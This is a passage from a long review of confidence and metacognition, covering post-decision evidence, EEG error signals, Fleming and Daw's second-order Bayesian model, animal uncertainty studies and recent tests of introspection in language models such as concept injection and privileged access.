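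Evidence that arrives after the choice is a serious problem for anyone who uses metacognitive efficiency, the sensitivity of confidence relative to skill at the task, as evidence of a second-order system. A person can score well simply because they rated their confidence a few hundred milliseconds after choosing. Late evidence also makes first- and second-order models harder to distinguish, since choice and confidence can draw on one stream of evidence and differ only in when they sample it. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys may have done something similar, as Yeung and Summerfield note that LIP activity in the delay after the dots disappeared had its own influence on whether the monkeys took the sure bet.

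### New evidence on the screen

In *Neural mediators of changes of mind about perceptual decisions* (2018), Fleming, van der Putten and Daw controlled the late evidence directly. People judged the direction of a burst of moving dots, saw a second burst that always moved in the same direction, and then rated their confidence in the original choice from 0 per cent (certainly wrong) to 100 per cent (certainly correct). Each burst could be weak, medium or strong, which made nine combinations. The researchers adjusted the motion for each person so that the three strengths gave about 60, 75 and 90 per cent accuracy.

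Twenty-five people took part in a session outside the scanner and 22 in a session with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. As the second burst got stronger, confidence rose after correct choices and fell after errors. The fall was two to three times as steep as the rise, perhaps partly because confidence in correct choices had less room to rise. In the scanner, people rated their choice as probably wrong on 18.4 per cent of trials when the second burst was strong and 14.8 per cent when it was weak.

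To use the second burst, the brain has to convert evidence about direction into evidence about the choice. Leftward motion, for example, supports a "left" answer but counts against a "right" one. Activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked this converted evidence. It increased with the strength of the second burst after errors and decreased with it after correct choices, and it showed no relationship to the strength of the evidence before the choice.

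Areas further forward and to the side followed people's final confidence. Brain activity that appears to reflect confidence may instead reflect expected reward, because people usually expect to earn more when they are surer. Fleming and colleagues separated the two by paying people for accurate ratings, so a low rating for a wrong answer also earned money. These areas followed confidence even when people had changed their minds and stood to gain from a low rating.

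The experiment shows that people can combine old and new evidence to judge an earlier choice sensibly. It is weaker evidence about how they catch their own errors in ordinary life, where nobody gives them a second burst of information.

### The brain's late error signal

In *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015) studied errors that people noticed without this help. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp with millisecond precision. Twenty-eight people saw a series of colour words, each for 0.4 seconds. They had to press a key quickly if the word and its ink colour differed, and hold back if the two matched or the word was a repeat. If they pressed when they should have held back, they had to report the error with a second key.

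People pressed wrongly on about 43 per cent of the trials where they should have held back, and reported 68 per cent of those errors. The median response time was 457 milliseconds for the errors they reported, 511 for correct presses and 543 for the errors they did not report. This is roughly what the two-stage model predicts, because a hasty press leaves more evidence unused.

The researchers tracked a positive voltage over the centre and back of the head that behaves like a running total. Before a correct press, it rose to a fixed level, and it rose faster when the press came sooner. After an error that the person went on to report, it kept building and again reached a fixed level just before the report, rising faster when the report came sooner. After correct presses and unnoticed errors, it faded.

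EEG researchers had known the later part of this signal for decades as the error positivity, a slow wave that usually peaks 200 to 600 milliseconds after a response and is larger after errors. It has consistently distinguished the errors people notice from those they miss. An earlier wave, the error negativity, appears over the front and centre of the head at about the time of the wrong response. It didn't distinguish noticed from missed errors in Murphy and colleagues' experiment, and other studies have had mixed results.

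Desender and colleagues argue that the error positivity, a brain wave, reflects evidence that accumulates after a decision. If people report an error only when this evidence reaches a threshold, those who require more evidence should show a larger wave before they report one. An experiment that paid people to be cautious in reporting errors found this. The wave also grows as people become surer that they were wrong, and a larger wave predicts a more careful decision on the next trial. In the study of graded confidence, however, it was about the same size for "certainly correct" and "probably correct". The two differed only in a slightly later time window, which Desender and colleagues chose after the fact and treat with caution.

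Even if the wave reflects accumulation, it may not be a continuation of the earlier accumulation. Before the press, the signal builds whether the evidence favours pressing or holding back, but afterwards it builds only when evidence suggests an error. Murphy and colleagues also found that slow rhythms over the front of the head, which they attribute to the posterior medial frontal cortex, grew stronger around the time of noticed errors. These rhythms predicted how soon people would report the error and seemed to feed the later accumulation. New visual input can hardly have driven that accumulation, because the word had disappeared more than half a second before the typical report.

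Desender and colleagues therefore describe the later process as a distinct one that evaluates whether the choice was wrong, whereas the earlier process selects a response. In their simulations, the two versions were equally good at detecting errors and responded in the same way to changes in the task, so behaviour alone will not distinguish them. Fleming (2016), in *Changing our minds about changes of mind*, suggests that both may be right, and that an internal error signal may matter more after a person has pressed the wrong key than while a hand is still moving toward a target.

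Later recordings have not settled the matter. In *Distinct neural markers of evidence accumulation index metacognitive processing*, Stone, Mattingley and colleagues (2024) had 36 people judge moving dots and then rate how much they wanted to change their answer. A larger neural signal before the response was associated with less desire to change the answer, while a larger signal after the response was associated with more desire to change it, but only when the answer was wrong. This reversal is consistent with a process that collects evidence of error. But the same process should also operate when people doubt a correct answer, so it is harder to explain why the later association appeared only for wrong answers.

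*An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks* (2025) compared a visual task with an auditory one. The auditory task produced no clear error negativity, but it did produce an error positivity, which started later and lasted longer. The positivity evidently doesn't depend on the earlier negativity.

*Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* recorded from patients with epilepsy using electrodes inside the skull, which locate activity far better than EEG. It traced accumulation before the decision to the pre-supplementary motor area, part of the medial frontal cortex. It traced accumulation after the decision to the insula, a region folded deep in the side of the brain and one of several proposed sources of the error positivity. A post-decisional model reproduced both the behaviour and the recordings. The shift from one area to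 the other favours a distinct second process, though the study also found that the areas involved in accumulation, confidence and changes of mind overlapped.

### Time and unused evidence

To judge its choices this way, a system needs time between the choice and the confidence report, and evidence that the choice did not use. In people, evidence still in transit at the moment of choice lasts only a few hundred milliseconds. Desender and colleagues list other sources that could provide evidence for longer, including short-term memory of the stimulus (which can last several seconds), a sense of conflict between two responses, and facts that come to mind late.

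Extra time without new evidence can make an observer overconfident. Suppose the observer who answered "right" on a reading of +0.3 receives nothing more and counts the same reading again. The total rises to 0.6 and confidence to 0.77, but answers based on such a reading are still correct only 65 per cent of the time. Going back to a memory can help if the noise came from reading it, since a second reading averages some of the noise away, but it will repeat the error if the noise is in the memory itself. When a language model writes more text before rating its answer, that text can serve as late evidence only if it adds something the answer didn't already use.

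## Confidence as a second inference about one's own choice

In the two-reading example, the total of −0.6 still included the reading of +0.3 that had led to the answer "right", so knowing the observer's answer added nothing to what the total already showed about the dots. In a brain, however, the signal that moved the hand may have faded by the time the person judges the choice, or it may never have reached the circuits that make this judgment. In either case, the keypress is a clue to what the signal was.

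Fleming and Daw built their second-order model around this clue, and they introduce it with two people watching the same dots. The actor answers, and the rater says how likely the actor is to be right. The rater knows the actor's answer but not the evidence behind it. If the rater's own impression is weakly "left" and the actor says "right", the rater shouldn't simply conclude that the actor is wrong, because the actor saw the dots too and is usually right.

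Fleming and Daw propose that a person judging their own choice does the same calculation, with the decision signal in place of the actor's impression and the evaluation signal in place of the rater's.

### Two signals and a keypress

The model calls the decision signal X_act and the evaluation signal X_conf. Both are noisy readings of the true direction d (+1 for right, −1 for left), from a joint normal distribution:

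(X_act, X_conf) ~ N((d, d), Σ)

The matrix Σ contains the two variances, σ_act² and σ_conf², and the covariance, ρσ_actσ_conf. The correlation ρ is high when the same noise, such as a chance flicker in the display, affects both signals, and low when each signal has its own noise. The person answers "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise.

Confidence depends on X_conf and on the action a. By Bayes' rule,

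P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The first factor is what the evaluation signal indicates by itself, and the formula for it is the same as in the first-order model. The second is the probability that the person would have pressed this key if the dots were moving in direction d. To find it, the observer has to estimate the unseen decision signal. Given X_conf and d, that signal has a normal distribution with

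mean = d + ρ(σ_act/σ_conf)(X_conf − d)

standard deviation = σ_act√(1 − ρ²)

The probability of a "right" press is the share of this distribution above zero.

Suppose both noise levels are 1 and ρ is 0.5. The person has pressed "right", and the evaluation signal is −0.6.

| | If the dots moved right | If the dots moved left |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the evaluation signal alone | 0.23 | 0.77 |
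| Expected decision signal | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Probability of pressing "right" | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Product of the two probabilities | 0.137 | 0.137 |

The two products are almost equal, so confidence is about 0.50. Without the action as evidence, confidence would be 0.23, the same as for the post-decisional observer with a total of −0.6. The press is more than three times as likely if the dots moved right than if they moved left, which almost cancels the evidence that they moved left.

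With an evaluation signal of −1.5, taking the press into account raises confidence only from 0.05 to about 0.21, so the person detects an error. With a signal of zero, which favours neither direction, confidence is still 0.72 because the person knows that their choices are usually right.

### How the simpler models fit inside

Rearranging the formula for the mean shows when the action matters. If k stands for ρσ_act/σ_conf, then

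mean = (1 − k)d + kX_conf

When k is 1, d drops out. The press is then equally likely whichever way the dots moved, so it provides no evidence about their direction. This happens whenever ρ equals σ_conf/σ_act, as it does in both of the simpler models.

In the first-order model the two signals are identical, so the noise levels are equal and ρ is 1. In the post-decisional model, the evaluation signal combines the first reading with a later one. The average of two equally noisy readings has a standard deviation of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.71 with the first, so k is again 1. (Fleming and Daw add the readings instead of averaging them, which changes the scale but not the confidence.)

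If k is above 1, the action slightly lowers confidence that it was correct. This can happen when the evaluation signal is much less noisy than the decision signal but shares most of its noise. A "right" press is then evidence that the shared noise was pushing to the right, which makes a rightward reading of the evaluation signal less trustworthy.

### Catching errors and missing them

The next table shows how often an observer would detect errors, where an error counts as detected when confidence falls below 0.5. The decision signal has a noise level of 1 throughout, so the observer answers 84 per cent of trials correctly.

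| σ_conf | ρ | Errors detected | Correct answers doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 92% | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 57% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 34% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 13% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

An evaluation signal catches more errors when it is less noisy, but fewer when it is more closely correlated with the decision signal, because the noise that caused a wrong decision then tends to distort the evaluation too. In another model of confidence, the stochastic detection and retrieval model of memory, a higher correlation makes confidence *more* sensitive. Fleming and Daw point out that experiments could test which model is right.

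In the last row, the evaluation signal is a copy of the decision signal with more noise added. It never reveals an error, however far it falls below zero, because all its information about the dots came through the decision signal, and the press shows that the decision signal favoured "right". To detect errors, a separate evaluation signal therefore has to carry some evidence that the decision didn't use.

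The same two quantities, noise and correlation, determine whether self-evaluation is better or worse than performance. In standard signal detection theory, metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-d′/d′, can't exceed 1, because confidence has no information beyond what the decision had. Yet Fleming and Daw found many people with ratios above 1 when they pooled data from four studies. Maniscalco and Lau, who devised meta-d′, had suggested that such values might come from estimation error or from people shifting their criteria. The second-order model produces ratios above 1 when the evaluation signal is less noisy than the decision signal, and in simulations these ratios went together with more detected errors. It produces ratios below 1 when the evaluation signal is noisy. Because its signals are separate, the model can also account for brain injuries that affect confidence but not accuracy.

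So far the observer has known its own noise levels. Someone who is wrong about them will be over- or underconfident even if both signals are normal. Suppose the person with an evaluation signal of −0.6 believes their decision signal has a noise level of 0.5 when it is really 1, so they think they get 98 per cent of answers right when they get 84. Their confidence will be 0.94 on trials where they are right only half the time. Such mistaken beliefs about one's own mind are central to Fleming's later account of why confidence sometimes diverges from performance.

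### Learning from what one has done

The second-order model predicts that acting will change confidence, while the simpler models do not. In the second-order model, a person with an evaluation signal of −0.6 who rates their confidence before acting leans towards "left" and gives a rating of 0.77. If they then press "left", their confidence rises to 0.87, but if they press "right", their confidence in that answer is only 0.50. Presses that conflict with the evaluation signal are more common on errors, so ratings made after acting should separate correct answers from errors better than ratings made before.

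Fleming and Daw's simulations also showed lower overall confidence after acting, across a wide range of settings. This prediction is less secure, because an observer that knows its own noise levels is calibrated, and its average confidence must equal its accuracy. The relevant accuracy is that of the evaluation signal before acting and that of the choice afterwards. With both noise levels at 1, both accuracies are 84 per cent, so average confidence should not change. It should fall after acting if the evaluation signal is more accurate than the signal behind the choice, and rise if it is less accurate. A change in average confidence is therefore a poor test unless researchers know which signal is more accurate.

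Even when there is only one stream of evidence, a person's choice can become the best record left of what they saw if their memory of the evidence fades. Fleming and Daw suggest this as one reason for a bias in how people judge motion. After people say which side of a boundary some dots were moving towards, their estimates of the direction are biased to that side. Fleming and Daw extend the idea to preferences. People tend to value an object more after choosing it, and this might be because they have limited access to their own tastes and reasonably treat the choice as evidence of what they like. Psychologists usually explain the effect as an effort to reduce the discomfort of doubting one's choice.

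If this is right, researchers can't treat all measures of confidence as equivalent. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys took the sure bet instead of reporting a direction, so on those trials they had no report to learn from. A person who presses a key and then rates their confidence can also use the keypress as evidence.

### Rating before and after the answer

Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, ran an experiment close to the one needed to test the model. Fleming and Daw learned of it only after running their simulations. People worked on an anagram for 20 seconds, saw a word for about a third of a second, and said whether it was the solution. The wrong words were near misses, as SENATOR would be if the solution were TOASTER (the experiment was in Polish). One group rated their confidence after answering, another after seeing the word but before answering, and a third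 before seeing the word.

The analysis covered 86 people. Each step up the four-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.9 for those who rated after answering, about 1.5 for those who had seen the word but not yet answered, and 1.3 for those who hadn't seen it. Only the difference between the first two groups matters for the model, and it only just reached significance on a one-sided test (p = 0.046). Average confidence was 2.83 after answering and 2.93 before, too small a difference to mean much.

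Siedlecka and colleagues explain the result differently. They suggest that people keep processing the problem after they respond, so a later rating draws on more evidence. The experiment can't rule this out, because the people who rated second also rated later.

In *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, Wokke, Achoui and Cleeremans (2020) tried to limit the late evidence by leaving a one-second blank after the stimulus. People judged whether a set of moving dots was mostly red or mostly green. In the first experiment, a cue on each trial showed which key meant which colour, and people gave their confidence aloud before the cue, between the cue and the keypress, or after the keypress. With 15 people, metacognitive efficiency was higher after the keypress than before the cue (p = 0.014), but not reliably higher than between the cue and the keypress (p = 0.061).

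In a second experiment, with 19 people and fixed keys, efficiency was again higher when the rating came after the key press (p = 0.023). Pooling both experiments, Wokke and colleagues calculated that the data were about 19 times more likely if acting helped than if it made no difference. Choices made after the rating were no more accurate than choices made before it, which suggests that little useful evidence was still arriving. However, the effect was reliable only for efficiency, which adjusts the sensitivity of the ratings for skill at the colour task. Sensitivity without that adjustment did not differ reliably in either experiment. Average confidence fell slightly after acting in the second experiment, from 2.70 to 2.63, and did not change in the first.

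Wokke and colleagues also recorded EEG. In the half-second before people rated their confidence, rhythms over the motor areas and the front of the head were more closely synchronised if the person had already pressed a key. When another group had to say a random letter instead of rating their confidence, the key press made no such difference. The extra synchrony seems to reflect judging the action, not just having moved.

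### Taking the movement away

In *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance* (Filevich, Koß and Faivre, 2020), 23 people watched green stripes drifting left alternate with red stripes drifting right for five seconds, and had to decide which had been on screen longer. On half the trials, they pressed a key to answer and then rated their confidence. On the other half, they rated their confidence without answering first. They didn't know in advance which kind of trial they would get.

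Responding did not improve metacognition, although the researchers had preregistered the prediction that it would. Average confidence was practically the same in both conditions, and metacognitive efficiency was 0.22 with the response and 0.25 without it.

These efficiencies are very low, but having to guess the choices people hadn't reported weakened the test. The researchers based their guesses on another task, in which people held down a key to track whichever stripes were showing, and treated the key each person held for longer as that person's choice. On trials where people did answer, this guess matched the answer only 65.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers used the actual answers, efficiency was about 1. Filevich and colleagues simulated the loss of statistical power and concluded that it could explain part, but not all, of their null result.

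The experiment asked people to make up their minds even when they didn't press a key, and that silent decision may itself count as an action. If it is enough for the brain to register which option it chose, the second-order model predicts the same confidence with or without a key press. People were more confident when they responded faster, as in many other studies, but removing the response did not change their confidence. This result still counts against the idea that the movement itself, or the time it took, is an important source of confidence.

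### Disturbing the movement

In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) had people press a key with the left or right hand to say which of two noisy patches contained stripes. To interfere with the brain's preparation of the movement, they used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse through the scalp briefly disturbs a small area of the brain. They targeted the premotor cortex, where each side of the brain mainly plans movements of the opposite hand, and gave the pulse either shortly after the patches appeared or just after the keypress.

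The pulse changed confidence but not accuracy in the 17 people analysed. Their ratings on a four-point scale were about 0.74 points higher for correct answers than for errors when the pulse hit the side that controls the hand they used, but only about 0.52 points higher when it hit the side for the other hand. Pulses to the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, had no such effect in another 17 people. Fleming and colleagues then replicated the premotor result in 18 people who judged whether a central pattern was horizontal or vertical. This makes it unlikely that the pulse had simply drawn attention to one side of the screen.

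The paper describes the effect mainly as a loss of confidence in correct answers, but in the first experiment most of the difference came from higher confidence in errors. Both changes make confidence a worse guide to accuracy, as one would expect if the pulse had degraded the brain's record of its own action. But the pulse had an effect even when it came after the response, so it might instead have disturbed late evidence still accumulating in the premotor cortex.

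Other effects of movement fit the model less well. *Revealing subthreshold motor contributions to perceptual confidence* looked at muscle activity too weak to press a key. People were more confident on trials where it occurred, whether it was in the hand they then used or the other one. If they were treating the activity as evidence about which option the brain favoured, its effect on confidence should depend on the hand. The study suggests that people may take a twitch in the other hand as a sign that they have just corrected an error.

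*Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* (2026) describes a finding that people become more confident, but no more accurate, when the experimenter makes the response more effortful. An ideal observer would ignore effort imposed by someone else. Movement evidently affects confidence in more than one way, so a change in confidence after a movement doesn't necessarily come from the inference Fleming and Daw describe.

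### Choosing against clicking

*Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* describes an experiment by Kvam and colleagues that poses a more direct problem for the plain post-decisional model. People watched moving dots for half a second until they heard a tone. In one condition they then chose left or right, and in the other they made a fixed response unrelated to the direction. Between 0.05 and 1.5 seconds later, they rated the direction from 0 (certainly left) to 100 (certainly right).

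In an ordinary accumulation model, making a choice doesn't change the running total of evidence, so the pooled confidence ratings of people who chose left or right should have the same distribution as ratings made without a choice. Fleming and Daw report that ratings after a choice were less extreme and more accurate. *On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory* adds that a choice could either strengthen or weaken later confidence, depending on the delay.

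Fleming and Daw count this effect in favour of their model, but the dots were still moving after the choice. Choosing could have changed how people took in the later motion, which is how Kvam and colleagues explain the effect. A post-decisional model that included this change would also fit the effect.

### Too flexible?

The first-order model has one noise level, while the second-order model has two noise levels and a correlation, and a person's mistaken beliefs about these can add three more parameters. Because the second-order model contains the simpler models, it can always fit data at least as well as they can, so a good fit is weak support unless the comparison penalises the extra parameters. The second-order model also allows metacognitive efficiency to be high or low. Low efficiency could come from a noisy evaluation signal or from one too closely tied to the decision, and the efficiency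 score alone is not enough to tell which.

Fleming and Daw regard some of this flexibility as a virtue. Psychologists have argued over whether confidence comes from a degraded copy of the decision signal or from a parallel one, and in the model these are different settings of the same quantities. The model is still constrained, because its decision noise has to match the person's accuracy and high efficiency should go with frequent error detection. But Fleming and Daw mostly compared the general patterns that the three models produce. A stricter test would fit all three to the same people's choices and ratings, then check their predictions on new trials.

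Even that might not separate the second-order model from the post-decisional one. A second-order observer with the settings in the first row of the error table, who detects 92 per cent of errors, behaves exactly like a post-decisional observer who gets three more readings after the choice, so no number of choices and ratings would be enough to distinguish them. The folded X doesn't help either, because all three models produce it. Desender and colleagues had a similar problem with their two versions of late accumulation.

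The effect of acting on confidence is supposed to distinguish these models, but it is hard to isolate. People would probably be more confident in answers they had chosen than in answers a computer had picked at random, but every model predicts this, because people usually choose an answer when they have evidence for it. An experimenter would have to compare trials on which the evaluation signal was the same, and behaviour doesn't reveal that signal. A leaky accumulator makes the models even harder to distinguish. If it loses some of the early evidence, a rational observer should use the action as a clue, even though confidence still comes from the later state of the same total.

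The experiments so far modestly support the claim that people judge a choice more accurately once they have made it. They support the second-order explanation much less, because late evidence could produce most of the same results.

### Second-order without introspection

In this model, "second-order" means that the calculation uses one signal and an action to estimate another signal. It doesn't imply that a person is reflecting on their own thoughts. The same equations describe someone judging a stranger's answer, which isn't introspection. A study that Filevich and colleagues cite suggests that people judge their own decisions better than equivalent ones they only watch, but the model can explain this through different noise levels and correlations, without any special inner access.

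Fleming and Daw describe what a brain would need to compute but leave open how it does so. The two signals could come from different areas, or from the same neurons at different times. Either way, the brain has to combine evidence with a record of the action somewhere, whichever sense supplied the evidence and whichever limb made the response. Fleming and Daw's main candidate for this area is the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. In one study of monkeys, neurons there represented the chosen response differently after right and wrong choices, before the animals received feedback.

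The equations don't require the calculation to be conscious or to take place in a brain, and researchers have since applied the model to language models. If a person's confidence ratings followed the equations perfectly, this would show that the person was combining a second source of evidence with knowledge of their choice, but not whether they were aware of doing so.

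## The sceptical view that confidence needs no self-monitoring

Sceptics about metacognition think that people, monkeys and language models can often tell their good answers from their bad ones without any self-monitoring. It may be enough to notice that a question looks hard, or to act cautiously when the evidence is weak.

### Wrong reasons and useful cues

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour, and give plausible but mistaken explanations. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that such explanations come from general ideas about why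 people do things, which an onlooker could apply just as well.

This is a bigger problem for self-explanations than for confidence, because people can be wrong about why they gave an answer and still know roughly how likely it is to be right. The psychologist Asher Koriat's work is more directly relevant. In 1997 he argued that people infer how well they have learned something from cues, such as how familiar the material seems, rather than sensing the strength of the memory directly.

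A person can give informative confidence ratings using only a cue, such as a question's topic. Suppose a quiz-taker answers 50 questions on football and 50 on opera, getting 80 per cent of the football questions and 40 per cent of the opera questions right. Without considering individual answers, the quiz-taker reports 80 per cent confidence in every football answer and 40 per cent in every opera answer. These ratings are perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC is 0.71, the same as for Gemma's stated confidence. Within either topic, however, the ratings don't help identify the mistakes. A researcher can therefore test whether confidence comes from a cue by holding the cue constant and checking whether confidence still tracks accuracy.

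### Animals that decline the test

Experimenters test animals by offering them a way out of difficult trials, much like Kiani and Shadlen's sure bet. In the 1990s J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to give one response to a high tone and another to any lower tone. A third response let it skip the trial, which it did mainly when the lower tone was very close to the high one. Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* describes a memory test in which Smith's group showed two rhesus monkeys a series of pictures and then a single picture. The monkeys could respond "there", "not there" or "don't know". Like people, they tended to use "don't know" for pictures from the middle of the series, which are the hardest to remember.

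A simple objection to the dolphin experiment is that tones near the boundary earned fewer rewards, so the dolphin may have learned to treat them as a third kind of tone for which skipping was the best response. This associative learning requires no sense of being uncertain.

Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys was harder to explain in this way. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. On some trials it could decline the test beforehand and get a less attractive food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a later study of an Arctic fox, reports that the monkeys' accuracy fell as the delay got longer, and that they declined more tests after long delays. When they could decline, however, they stayed accurate even after long delays.

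A monkey might remember a picture on one trial and forget it on the next, so it couldn't use the picture alone to decide when to decline a test. The length of the delay was a better cue, but a monkey that relied only on the delay would do no better on the tests it accepted than on compulsory tests after the same delay. Kiani and Shadlen later used the same comparison.

### Being uncertain and knowing it

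In a 2008 paper, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that such behaviour needs only first-order states, meaning beliefs and desires about the world. Suppose a correct answer is worth one unit of food and declining is worth 0.6. The monkey should take the test if it believes with a strength of 0.9 that the picture was a flower, and decline if the strength is 0.4. It needs beliefs only about flowers and food, not about its own memory. This account is much like the first-order model of confidence, but described in terms of beliefs instead of neural firing.

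According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024), Carruthers and colleagues also suggested that animals may simply respond to a feeling, such as anxiety when they are uncertain or curiosity when they lack information. The psychologist Josef Perner describes the underlying problem as the difference between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A monkey's uncertainty may lead it to act sensibly even if it doesn't know that it is uncertain.

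Experimenters had more success ruling out associative learning. In some studies they withheld feedback until the end of a block of trials, which made it hard for the animal to connect a reward with a particular stimulus. In others they switched to a new task, and monkeys still declined the difficult trials. Kornell, Son and Terrace had rhesus monkeys pick out a picture they had seen earlier, then choose between two icons. One gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, and the other gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the riskier icon more often after correct answers.

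Having the monkeys bet after answering also addresses another simple explanation, response competition. An animal with no strong inclination towards any answer may decline a test because no other response competes with declining. This can't happen if the animal has already answered, or if it must decide before seeing the test, as in Hampton's experiment. In one study, chimpanzees had to leave the computer and walk to a food dispenser before they knew whether they were right. They set off more often after correct answers.

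The evidence from other experiments is more mixed. When orangutans and gorillas could decline a memory test in advance, only one animal in each experiment avoided the tests it was likely to fail. Capuchin monkeys learned to use an "intermediate" response for medium-density patterns but rarely used an "uncertain" response, even when mistakes were penalised. This suggests macaques, which do use the "uncertain" response, aren't treating it as just another category. But capuchins are unusually willing to take risks, and they used the "uncertain" response more when the experimenters changed the rewards.

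Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain the primate results, and that great apes and some macaques monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. The debate shifted because several kinds of test gave consistent results, and because disrupting parts of the frontal cortex impaired monkeys' confidence judgements without making their answers less accurate. Recordings such as those from the rats' orbitofrontal cortex added neural evidence of confidence, though a first-order signal could produce the same activity.

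This consensus concerns procedural metacognition, in which an animal follows rules of thumb such as looking for more information when it can't easily remember something. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* explains that declarative metacognition requires the animal to represent the rule explicitly. Carruthers's objection still applies to this second kind. Hampton (2019) takes a middle position, that monkeys are sometimes metacognitive and that some of this metacognition seems to rest on introspection of states only the animal can observe, such as a memory.

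Monkeys can also be misled about their own performance. In a matching task, changing the contrast of the pictures changed rhesus monkeys' confidence without changing their accuracy. People rely on imperfect cues too, so Subias and colleagues question whether an animal's use of an external cue should automatically rule out metacognition. A sceptic could instead conclude that human confidence also involves less self-monitoring than people think.

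### Privileged access

Comşa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), propose a "lightweight" definition under which a language model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), think this definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer.

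Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. A process counts as introspection only if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. A model's confidence rating would then have to predict its errors better than another model could using no more computation.

Their own test case was sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. They had four models from OpenAI and Google write a sentence and then state whether the setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model's, and both sets of judgments were no better than chance.

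This shows how a report can seem introspective when it depends only on the visible text. But it is a weak test of whether models can introspect at all, because the software applies the temperature after the network computes its logits, so the network has no direct record of it to report.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) applied a strict version of the standard to control of internal states. Models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from a probe of their activations. Because the sentence was fixed and the prompt didn't explain the score, an outsider couldn't tell from the text what the score measured. Across four models and three datasets, the effects were small and inconsistent. In the sentiment test, the probe's reading tended to rise even when the scores were random.

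### What the input already reveals

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, keep privileged access as their first condition for introspection and add a second, which they call second-order computation. The report must come from a state that represents something about another of the system's states, such as "my answer was a guess". Their example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. It could reliably detect tampering, using information that outsiders lack, without representing its own processing.

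This condition is stricter than Fleming and Daw's second-order model, whose equations don't settle whether the system represents the decision signal as its own.

Singh and colleagues then re-examined two studies that had seemed to show introspection. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues recorded a language model's activations as it read sentences describing good or bad behaviour, and used those activations to sort the sentences into two groups. They showed the model some of the sentences with their group labels and had it label new ones. The model seemed to need access to its own activations to label them correctly.

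However, the labels were also predictable from the sentences. For one version of the task, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the fixed numbers that represent each token before the network processes it, and the classifier matched or beat the model. For another version, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe that defined the groups. The resulting groups still depended on the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and the model did little better than always guessing the more common group.

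The second study examined conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict which of three categories its own internal response to the conflict fell into. Llama 3 and Gemma 3 were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time. Classifiers given only the representations of words like "France" and "Rome", with no information about the conflict, were right 50 to 57 per cent of the time.

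The classifiers in the second study learned from several hundred examples, while the models had 30. The comparison therefore shows that the task can be done from the input alone, but not that the models did it that way. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of either task might reveal privileged access.

### Detecting an injected concept

An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the activations directly, so that the text contains no sign of the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To represent a concept such as bread, Lindsey took the model's activations after a request to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations after requests about other words. Lindsey then added the result to the activations in a new conversation, a form of steering that the paper calls concept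 injection.

In the prompt, researchers told the model that they might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own answer. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

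Lindsey lists four criteria for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, the state must affect the report without going through the model's own output, and the model must represent the state internally as its own before reporting it. Lindsey accepts that the experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth. In one failure, the injected concept was "ocean". The model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean was calm, so the concept had affected the output without producing a correct report.

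Singh and colleagues asked what the successful reports track. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual on the same trials on which someone had tampered with it, so the model could have been detecting either the tampering or just an unusual state. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but nobody touched its activations. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often classified these trials as injections.

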